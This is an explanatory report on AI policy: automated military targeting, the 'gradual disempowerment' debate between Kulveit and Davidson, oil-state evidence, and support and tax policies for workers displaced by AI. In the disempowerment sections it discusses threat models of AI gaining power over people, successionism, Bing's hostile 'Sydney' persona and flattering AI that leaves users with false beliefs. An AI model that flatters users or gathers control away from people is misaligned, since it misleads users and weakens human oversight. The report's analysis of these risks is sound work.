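When people may be killed, choosing a military target meets none of the conditions for letting AI decide. Whether a strike is lawful depends on who is there and on how much harm to civilians its military value could justify, and no agreed measure settles that. Those killed cannot appeal, and feedback is slow, as it has been since the Minab strike, and often comes from the side that fired.

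Human targeting also goes wrong, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed, and a more accurate system could save lives. The argument for automation is strongest in defence against incoming missiles, because there are only seconds to react and the target is normally an object rather than a person. Even so, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. For strikes planned in advance, an army could give AI the power to stop an attack but not to approve one. If the software detected a school in recent images, it would block the strike until a person had investigated. Commanders can often try again if a mistaken block lets a real target escape, but they can't undo a mistaken strike.

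## Could job loss and delegation together weaken citizens' political power?

A hospital, a tax office and an army might each have good reasons to hand some decisions to AI, and thousands of employers might have good reasons to stop hiring. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such choices could together leave citizens with much less influence than anyone intended, and that the loss might be permanent. Their hypothesis does not require AI systems to plot to seize power, which is the better-known fear, or to become much more capable suddenly.

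### Why institutions need people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that institutions need people's work, taxes and service, and so cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and a government that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

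The next premise is that AI removes this need through both job loss and delegation. When people lose their jobs, employers no longer have to satisfy them and the government collects less tax from them. When agencies delegate decisions to AI, they need fewer of the officials who could refuse an order or, like the social workers in Kungsbacka, walk out. Citizens would keep some leverage if they still earned most of the country's income or still staffed the ministries, courts and police, so the danger is greatest if they lose both roles.

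Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI that writes, recommends and converses could keep spreading such an idea anyway. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and people later found they could easily get other companies' models to behave the same way. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of machines helping to spread a pattern of behavior.

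The last premise is that losses in one area cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Replacing lost wages with state payments can also add to the problem. Suppose a worker earns £30,000 and receives £3,000 in benefits. AI takes over the job and the state makes up the lost wage, keeping the person's income at £33,000. If a hostile government stopped its payments, the person would now lose all of that income, rather than about a tenth of it as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the person's security now depends on the state, just as the state's need for people is shrinking.

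### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be comfortable, even rich, but have less and less control over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, so what households want largely determines what firms produce. Suppose output grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while household spending doubled from 70 to 140. Households would be twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because they would direct only 14% of the economy, and much of the rest might go into building data centres. Their disempowerment would become absolute if demand from data centres raised land and energy prices so much that 140 bought less food and housing than 70 once did.

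The same distinction applies to the state. In the milder case, elections continue, crime falls and public services improve, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and to tell them what the existing law is. In the extreme case, a government that can predict and suppress protest pursues its own survival and treats citizens as a nuisance.

Relative disempowerment is much more plausible than absolute disempowerment. In Restrepo's model, workers grow no poorer but their share of income falls towards zero, which is the economic half of relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment also requires that prices rise faster than people's remaining income or that the law stops protecting them, and that nobody manages to reverse this. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction, but that conclusion depends on many more steps.

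### Evidence from oil states

No government is yet funded largely by the profits of AI. The closest comparison is with *rentier states*, which are funded largely by income from a resource such as oil rather than by taxes on their citizens. In theory, their rulers can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression, which leaves citizens with little bargaining power. Drago and Laine (2025) apply this to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. The *intelligence curse* is their term for the incentive for powerful people and organisations to invest in AI instead of in human beings, once AI can do the work. They expect it to be stronger than the effect of oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to prepare their people for other work, and because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

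Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also uses the rentier comparison, is therefore wrong to describe most Omanis as living in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers provide welfare when they feel threatened, and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the early 1970s. If they are right, rulers would have less reason to provide welfare if AI made rebellion hopeless.

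Scholars still dispute whether oil harms democracy. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that oil states might be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their history, so they compared each country with itself over time. Using data going back to 1800, they found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources.

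Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross think this is because governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies in the 1970s. They cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

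Two later studies fit this explanation. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, found that the harm came from changes in government revenue rather than from resource income itself. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, looked at 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among these countries. Government revenue fell after the peak and pro-democracy protests increased. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, but Andersen and colleagues consider that unlikely.

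Ross has the stronger argument for recent decades. But this evidence is mostly about dictatorships that survive, while the fear about AI is that democracies will decay. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on countries that are already democratic.

Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil, and it saved the proceeds in a public fund now worth over $300,000 per person. Its experience shows that a strong democracy can handle a large income its citizens did not earn. But oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue and Norwegians still do the country's work, so Norway is not evidence that a democracy could manage without its workers.

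Guyana is a harder test because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. Oil now supplies over 37% of government revenue. The governing party delayed an election due in 2019, lost it in 2020 and refused for five months to give up power. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame the crisis on a winner-takes-all system and ethnic divisions that are much older than the oil industry. They found no oversized security force and almost no growth in the share of people who work for the state. But oil production began only in late 2019, so some effects may not have appeared yet.

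The history of oil also suggests a dilemma for governments. Oil did little visible harm to democracy when foreign companies kept most of the profits. If AI companies keep most of their profits, governments will still depend on ordinary taxpayers, but the companies could become powerful enough to dictate policy. Taxing AI profits heavily would weaken the companies but make the state more like a rentier.

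### Could people live on capital and transfers?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity would lose control of the economy. If AI systems own nothing, the income they generate goes to the people who own them, and governments can tax it. He suggests that a government could give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that they would not depend on a new payment every year.

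Pensioners are strong evidence that people can keep political influence without doing paid work. They already live on savings and transfers. Britain's yearly pension increases and the outcry over Ansell's proposed tax both show their influence.

Kulveit replies to Davidson that property rights seem solid in Britain and America because the state enforces them. People who live on shares and transfers therefore have more to lose if the state turns against them. Another reply on Kulveit's behalf is that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. It may also be hard to own the right assets while the economy is changing quickly. According to the same reply, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

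Pensioners also have the support of workers, who would be missing from a fully automated economy. Most workers expect to retire, and many have retired parents, so they are willing to pay for pensions. The comparison is reassuring about the next decade or two, if most voters still work. It is much less reassuring about a country in which almost everyone lives on transfers funded by the output of machines that a few people own. Davidson concedes that, by default, only a small fraction of people would own the capital.

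### Votes and AI advisers

People who lose their jobs can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, relies on this to answer the disempowerment argument, saying that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. There is some support for this, since people in places affected by import competition and industrial robots did change how they voted.

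Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue. They worry that elected politicians will keep formal authority but lose real authority, like a minister who cannot tell what an AI-drafted bill would do. Kulveit's example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the name of a king who has no say in how much it takes or where it goes. A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way because they knew what could happen if they didn't. The commenter is right about how the process began, but the later monarchs also show that a ruler who can no longer win a fight may keep giving up power without one. Citizens facing an automated police force could be in the same position.

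Davidson expects AI itself to help. Truthful AI advisers can warn leaders that a policy will end in disaster, and everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. This depends on people wanting the truth. Leaders often choose bad advisers now, and users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. Davidson takes this problem seriously and imagines companies that sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, then come to believe the flattery themselves.

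In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit supports giving each person an AI representative but doubts that this would be enough, because companies and governments would have AI too. A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human and can be outwitted. In future, the person's cheap AI might face the most powerful model the company can afford. The company's AI systems could also share information and work towards a single goal, while a million citizens' AI systems would have to reconcile their users' differing wishes. Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering them.

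Commenters on Kulveit's post replied that AI representatives might coordinate far better than people do. One proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and let these AIs debate in a parliament as large as the population. That would remove the advantage of the rich, but it would work only if the government were already willing to share power, which supports Kulveit's main point.

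Davidson also thinks people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens. A coup may leave no time to respond, whereas a slow decline gives people years to study the problem, with better AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the decline could damage the means of correcting it. The danger depends on what needs correcting. A parliament can repeal a law on automated benefits in a week, but may need years to rehire and train the caseworkers who could replace the software. Waiting is therefore riskiest where agencies are losing people and skills they could not quickly replace.

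### Would AI systems or a few people end up with the power?

Davidson disagrees most strongly about who would gain. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI is truthful and does what they want, it is hard to see why they would let themselves lose control, since they would see the danger coming and are few enough to strike a deal. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though developers know how to align AI, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

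Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control leaders have. The head of a large institution often serves its interests and would be replaced for ignoring them. If AI were loyal to the American government as an institution, everyone in it, including the president, might end up only approving the AI's proposals. If it were loyal to the president instead, the president would become a dictator, and much of the country would resist. Another reply is that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI does whatever it wants.

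This dispute is about what happens after most citizens have already lost political power. Davidson agrees that a state has less reason to look after people once it no longer needs their work, and that power could become concentrated without anyone setting out to seize it. That is the more relevant danger over the next one to three decades, while people still largely control AI. Well before they lost control of AI, a few owners and officials could come to need everyone else much less.

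### Is handing control to a good AI a loss?

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could learn more about how far governments treat people well because they need them, how strongly competition pushes organisations to delegate, and whether AI representatives can cooperate on behalf of people who disagree.

Some of the disagreement is about values, which better evidence would not settle. Davidson describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends, even if nobody's quality of life fell. Someone who cares only about how well people live might welcome relative disempowerment, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would object even if the AI governed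 better, much as the subjects of a well-run colony may still want independence. Others think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to take humanity's place, a view Davidson calls successionism.

The two sides differ less in practice than in principle, because "well aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes the AI serves or how anyone would know. Even someone who cares only about results has reason to keep the power to take decisions back, since the AI might be less trustworthy than it seemed. The disagreement about values would become urgent only if people could verify that an AI was trustworthy and then had to choose whether to make the handover permanent.

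### Signs to look for by the mid-2030s

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In their view, the intelligence curse is taking hold when ordinary countries' budgets start to resemble those of resource-dependent states. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich states, in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. This sign could mislead if used alone. Norway would have shown it decades ago, and Ireland, which remains a healthy democracy, already gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, much of it from a few American companies.

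Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how complex legislation becomes and how well democratic procedures still influence results. The last of these matters most, because the others could change without citizens losing any power. More specific tests might look like this:

| What to watch | Would support the argument | Would weaken it |
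|---|---|---|
| Schools and health care | Governments spend less on people as AI profits replace wages in the tax base | Spending holds up or rises |
| Demands of displaced voters | Large majorities want income support or limits on AI and repeatedly fail to get them | They win them within an election or two |
| Rejected AI systems | Agencies keep using them because nobody else can do the work | Agencies return the work to people |
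| Policing of protest | Governments use automated forces for orders that officers might refuse | Human officers keep the power to refuse |
| Ownership of AI | A shrinking group receives most of the returns | Most households receive a growing share |

Governments ignored majorities and cut school budgets long before AI, so a single case would be weak evidence that AI had reduced citizens' power. Researchers would need to compare countries where AI has displaced many workers and officials with similar countries where it has displaced few. If citizens lose influence equally in both groups, AI is probably not the cause. If citizens keep their influence while most still have jobs, that would support Davidson's view that there is time to respond. It would not show what happens when a state no longer needs their work.

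## Which policies could support displaced workers?

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policy responses to AI job loss into four groups. *Brakes* slow the automation of jobs to give people time to adjust. *Steers* influence what workers and employers choose, for example by drawing young people into nursing or rewarding firms that buy AI their staff can use. *Buffers*, such as unemployment benefits, limit the harm to people who still lose work. *Shifts* change the role of paid work in people's lives, perhaps by giving everyone an income whether or not they have a job.

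The right mix of policies depends on how many people lose work and for how long. *Resilient by Design*, a proposal for two safety nets, argues that if unemployment rises only briefly, governments should insure people against lost income and help them move to other jobs. If joblessness is widespread and lasting, an income guarantee matters more.

### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance goes to people who lost a job through no fault of their own, earned enough over roughly the previous year and are looking for work. States set the amounts, and some pay very little. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks. A financial analyst there who earned $120,000 a year would get $3,300 over those 12 weeks, compared with about $27,700 from the old job. Massachusetts pays for up to 30 weeks.

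Most new graduates and freelancers don't qualify for unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 government finding that almost three quarters of unemployed people who might qualify had not applied. Confusing rules and complicated forms deter people from applying.

Congress had to fix these gaps quickly during the pandemic. NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from a workers' rights group, describes three temporary programmes. One covered people states normally exclude, another added weeks of benefits, and the third raised weekly payments to roughly match lost wages. The share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88%, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. But the share was 90% in California and 25%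 in Florida, so federal money did not overcome the effect of strict state rules.

In October 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* called for higher and longer-lasting unemployment benefits, common eligibility rules and better data. It also proposed changing employers' incentives, because an employer's tax bill generally rises when its former staff claim benefits, which gives it a reason to contest their claims. Equitable Growth proposes federal minimum standards and benefits that expand automatically when unemployment jumps. It also discusses a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment to people who are looking for work but don't qualify for the main benefit. If AI's main effect so far is on hiring, the allowance is the most relevant of these measures, because it would reach graduates who haven't been hired.

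A separate programme for people displaced by AI would be hard to run because someone would have to decide who qualifies. A call centre that has never bought AI might lay off workers after losing a contract to a rival that uses chatbots, and those workers might not know about the chatbots. Employers' explanations are a poor basis for deciding who gets paid, since the number of job cuts they attribute to AI has swung wildly within a few months. The Economic Policy Institute warns that an AI-only programme would also depend on Congress to keep renewing it, and NELP argues against adding any new system on top of the old one. The best argument for special treatment is that people whose occupation is disappearing may need help for longer. A state could provide that by extending benefits in any occupation where vacancies have collapsed, whatever the cause.

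Michael Solon and the former senator Phil Gramm object to both training and income support, arguing that earlier safety nets did little for displaced workers and that new ones could "idle millions of workers". Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 that found benefits did little to discourage work. Very generous benefits might discourage it more, but that would matter less if there were few jobs to take.

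In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a former Labor Department official, proposes changing both the support displaced workers receive and who runs it. Workers would choose between a state fund and one run by a union or similar organisation, and the chosen fund would pay their benefits and help them retrain. Unions in Sweden and Denmark have long had close ties to unemployment funds. When Sweden sharply raised the funds' fees in 2007, union membership fell by several percentage points within two years, which suggests that the funds had helped unions keep members. The plan therefore addresses lost bargaining power as well as lost income. A fund that relies on workers' contributions would still struggle if too few people remained in work, though the plan also includes federal subsidies.

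Reforms to unemployment insurance work best when people can find a comparable job within months. A federal scheme can add 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, but its triggers work so badly that Congress has passed temporary expansions nine times. Even 26 weeks of regular benefits plus the full 20-week extension would run out before the end of a year-long search. Equitable Growth accepts that a reformed system would fall short if AI restructured much of the labour market.

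### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits normally stop when someone takes a full-time job, even one that pays much less. Wage insurance then pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. The main evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

Workers aged 50 or over could receive up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, without having to retrain, as Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, explains. They qualified only if the new job paid $50,000 or less, according to Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024). Suppose a 55-year-old insurance clerk who earned $60,000 takes a job at $45,000. The gap is $15,000, so the programme would add $7,500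 a year and bring the clerk's income to $52,500. The law also capped the total at $10,000, so the money would run out after 16 months. Other workers would fare differently:

| Old salary | New salary | Yearly payment | Income in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $120,000 | $80,000 | None, because the new salary is too high | $80,000 |
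| $60,000 | No job | None | None from this programme |

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total in the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. The higher total earnings suggest that the payments did not usually push people into poor jobs and leave them on low pay, as some had feared. Hyman and colleagues also calculated that the programme paid for itself, even under conservative assumptions. An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggested that wage insurance and the programme's retraining may have had similar long-run effects.

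These results are encouraging for a policy that doesn't require retraining or a forecast of which skills will be in demand. But the comparison is most informative about people close to 50 who lost their jobs because of trade. Hyman and colleagues' model also leaves out the effect of many people accepting lower pay at once, which could reduce wages for everyone competing with them.

Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has promoted wage insurance for years. His earlier version, which Brookings (2016) describes, would have tied payments to the size of the loss and worked alongside unemployment insurance. He returned to the subject in autumn 2026 in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Anthropic has also proposed some form of wage insurance.

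The cost of wage insurance depends on how quickly people lose work. Suppose each displaced worker finds a job paying $15,000 less and draws $7,500 a year for two years, with no cap. RAND's estimate of displaced work, spread over 15 years, is equivalent to roughly 1.1 to 1.6 million workers a year, and insuring them would cost $17 to $24 billion a year. If the same displacement took three years, the yearly cost would be $80 to $120 billion, still less than 0.5% of national income. The policy would fail some workers even while it remained affordable, because it pays nothing to people who cannot find a job and only postpones the loss for those whose pay has not recovered after two years.

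### Retraining

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls skills "the most powerful defense against technological disruption". Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has raised $500 million for a fund to help workers through the transition, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. If ten million people were displaced, the fund would have $50 for each of them, so it can pay for experiments but not a national programme.

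American training programmes have a mixed record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports on a trial of the main federal programme in 28 areas. The trial randomly gave some job seekers access to funding for training and others only advice and help with job searches. Individual help from staff raised earnings, but there was little evidence that access to training funds did so within 30 months. Many people without the funding found training elsewhere, so the comparison understates any benefit of training itself.

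Programmes that prepare people for particular jobs in one industry have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials in which participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34%. These programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, taught them what local employers needed, and helped with problems such as transport. Participants earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations, which suggests that contacts with employers and recognised qualifications mattered as much as the lessons. Most participants had started on low pay, however, so programmes that train people for jobs such as computer support have little to offer a displaced lawyer.

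Computer support is also an awkward example because AI can do much of the work. Several of the successful programmes trained people for information technology or office work, while Project QUEST in San Antonio trained many of its participants for health care. Suppose a year-long course costs $28,000, including lost pay, and raises later pay by $7,000 a year. The higher pay would take four years to cover the cost. If AI took over the occupation after three, $7,000 of the cost would not be recovered, and the graduate would have to start again.

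The safest occupations don't have enough vacancies for every displaced worker. Brookings recommends a large effort to train skilled nurses and building workers, who are in short supply. But official projections show only about 190,000 openings a year for registered nurses, roughly a sixth of the number of workers displaced at the bottom of RAND's range. Once the vacancies are filled, training mostly changes who gets the job. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in France by varying how many young, educated job seekers in each area received help with finding work. Those who got help were more likely to find a stable job, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. Retraining can therefore fail even at moderate levels of job loss, while its average results for participants still look good.

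A more modest policy would train people before they lose their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, have proposed a tax credit for employers worth 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. An employer would have to spend about $8,300 per employee to receive the full amount. The credit might help current staff adapt, but it would not help people without an employer.

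### Guaranteed income

A guaranteed income is a regular payment that people can spend as they like. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI lowers the demand for labour more permanently, according to Fortune (2026). A universal basic income goes to everyone, whereas most trials have selected people on low incomes.

OpenResearch, a non-profit partly funded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ran the largest American trial of a guaranteed income. It randomly chose 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived in low-income households. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about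 $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. A later revision raised the estimated loss of earnings to about $2,000 a year and the estimated fall in labour-force participation from 2 percentage points to 3.9. Recipients therefore earned roughly 15 cents less for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the quality of their jobs did not improve.

Recipients spent about $310 more a month, with the largest increases for food, rent and transport. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these improvements soon faded. Recipients used more medical care, but the researchers found no improvement in physical health, including in blood tests.

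A German trial gave about 120 people €1,200 a month for three years and found no fall in working hours. All of them lived alone and most had jobs, and the group was so small that the trial could have missed a modest effect. Together, the trials suggest that most people who receive a payment of this size keep working. Whether they do matters less if AI has made jobs scarce, since anyone who works less may leave work for someone else.

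Every recipient in these trials lived in an economy with plenty of jobs. They could treat the money as an addition to wages, knew that it would end, and were too few to affect local rents or pay. Nobody raised taxes to fund the trials. Such trials cannot show how people would live if they expected never to work again, or what landlords would charge if every tenant had another $1,000 a month. They also cannot test whether a government would keep paying people whose work it no longer needed, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

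Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $3.2 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits or extra tax from people who don't need the money. That is about a tenth of national income and more than half of what the federal government collects. Paying the same amount only to the ten million people economists expected AI to push out of the labour force by 2050 in a rapid scenario would cost $120 billion a year.

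Unlike wage insurance, a guaranteed income supports people who can't find work, but $12,000 a year is about a fifth of a typical full-time salary. Paying every adult $60,000 a year would take about half of today's national income. Growth from AI could eventually make that affordable if governments found a way to tax it. Until then, a universal payment is an expensive way to help the minority who have lost their jobs, and it is too small to replace their wages.

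### Notice, reporting and limits on dismissal

Some policies act before people lose their jobs, and the mildest is advance notice. American employers with at least 100 staff must generally give 60 days' notice of a closure or mass layoff, but most of the law's thresholds require at least 50 job losses at one site, so a firm that cuts ten people in each of eight offices need not give notice. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2021) found that Swedish workers entitled to longer notice spent less time without work and got better-paid new jobs. Notice is cheap and seems to help if other jobs are available.

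Since March 2025, New York has asked employers reporting layoffs whether automation contributed, and hardly any said yes in the first year. In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. Another bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve official forecasts for each occupation and federal tracking of AI-related layoffs, and would study a rapid retraining programme, according to Fortune. These bills would produce better evidence but would not pay anyone. Their figures would also depend on employers' honesty, and employers have less reason to admit using AI if doing so might lead to a tax.

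Some governments have restricted employers' ability to replace workers with AI. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, partly to protect students and patients. That year Beijing's labour authorities published a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after automating the job with AI. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not pass the risk on to the worker. Such rulings protect people who already have jobs, but they may also make employers more reluctant to hire, which would hurt the young people whose prospects have already worsened.

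### Shorter hours

If AI takes over a tenth of the work in an office, the employer can dismiss a tenth of the staff or cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 36. Germany subsidises shorter hours through *Kurzarbeit* (short-time work). The state replaces 60% of employees' lost take-home pay, or 67% if they have children. An employee without children whose monthly take-home pay falls from €2,400 to €1,200 would receive €720 from the state, for a total of €1,920. AI Frontiers credits the scheme with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis.

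German law allows short-time work only when the shortage of work is temporary, and AI may remove the work permanently. The scheme could still help if a recession and automation arrived together. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Short-time work could spread those losses over a longer period, but it would also subsidise some jobs that will not come back.

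A permanently shorter week either lowers workers' pay or raises the cost of each hour they work. When France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, many workers kept their monthly pay. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39?* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2002) found that people who had worked 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than those already working fewer. AI might prevent such job losses if it raised output per hour enough to cover the higher hourly cost. Shorter hours also can't share work between occupations that require different skills, so a displaced programmer couldn't take over the hours a nurse gives up.

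### Steering employers towards AI that assists workers

In the Hamilton Project paper *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. They want governments to encourage these technologies through purchasing, investment and tax rules. An agency might, for example, buy software that helps junior nurses recognise unusual symptoms rather than software that handles patients' calls without staff.

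It can be hard to tell in advance whether a tool will help workers or replace them. Software that writes surveyors' reports, for example, may help surveyors in a town where demand for surveys grows but put some out of work in a town where it doesn't. Steering technology toward helping workers is most practical where the government is the employer or the main customer, as in schools and many hospitals, because it can then decide which tools to buy and how staff will use them. No trial has yet shown that such policies can keep many people in work across an economy.

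### What slowing adoption would cost

The main objection to slowing automation is that it delays the benefits of AI for everyone. Suppose AI would add 1% to American national income each year. A two-year delay would then leave income about 2% lower, a loss of more than $600 billion a year, which is enough to pay ten million displaced workers $60,000 each. On these numbers, letting employers automate and compensating the people who lose out is much better than slowing automation.

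The argument is weaker against policies that slow only some automation. If a machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, delaying its adoption costs little. Slower job losses are also easier on workers, because more of the cuts can come through retirement. If firms are caught in the layoff trap, slowing automation could even leave those firms better off.

Compensation also helps only if the government pays it. The United States gained cheaper goods from trade with China and already had a program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost their jobs as a result. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that in the places hit hardest by import competition, spending on disability, retirement and medical benefits rose far more than spending on trade assistance.

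## How could governments tax AI and share its gains?

Support for displaced workers costs the most when wages, the main source of American tax revenue, are shrinking. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible new sources of revenue, from water fees for data centres to a levy on robotaxis.

The proposals have three aims that people often confuse: replacing lost revenue, slowing automation that society would not choose, and spreading the ownership of AI more widely. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, point out that raising revenue conflicts with slowing AI, because a tax that deters people from using AI leaves less AI to tax. Suppose employers spend $100 on AI before any tax. A 10% tax that reduces that spending by 5% raises $9.50, while a 100% tax that reduces it by 95% raises $5.

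### One employee and one AI system

American employers and employees each pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, and employees also pay income tax. Nobody pays payroll tax on software. A company that buys computer equipment can also deduct the whole price from its taxable profit at once, instead of spreading the deduction over the life of the equipment.

Suppose that a single employee and an AI system each cost an employer $100,000 a year. Of the AI's cost, $80,000 pays for wear, electricity and upkeep, and the other $20,000 is the return that investors require. Dynan and colleagues cite an official estimate that federal taxes take about 6% of such a return on new equipment. At 2026 federal rates, the comparison looks like this:

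| | Employee | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the employer | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Payroll taxes | $14,200 | $0 |
| Taxes on income | $11,600 | $1,200 |
| Left after tax | $74,200 | $98,800 |

The employer has no reason to prefer either the employee or the AI. But the employee would do the job for $74,200, while the AI requires $98,800 worth of equipment, power and investors' money. If the AI became slightly cheaper, the employer would switch to it, even though it would still be the more wasteful way to do the work.

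The real gap is smaller, because part of the payroll tax pays for the worker's pension, and the people who build and run the AI also pay tax on their wages. The write-off is easier to defend than it looks from the table, because employers also deduct wages at once, so slower write-offs would put machines at a disadvantage. But fast write-offs become a subsidy when a company borrows to buy the machine and deducts the interest too.

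Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American taxes took 25.5 to 33.5% of labour income. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment, objects that their argument leaves out the useful work people can do after a machine takes over their old tasks. This objection is fair when other jobs are easy to find.

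### Lower taxes on work

Governments could narrow the gap by taxing work less. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that switching to them from the 2010s tax system would raise employment by 4%. Dynan and colleagues note that abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper to employ.

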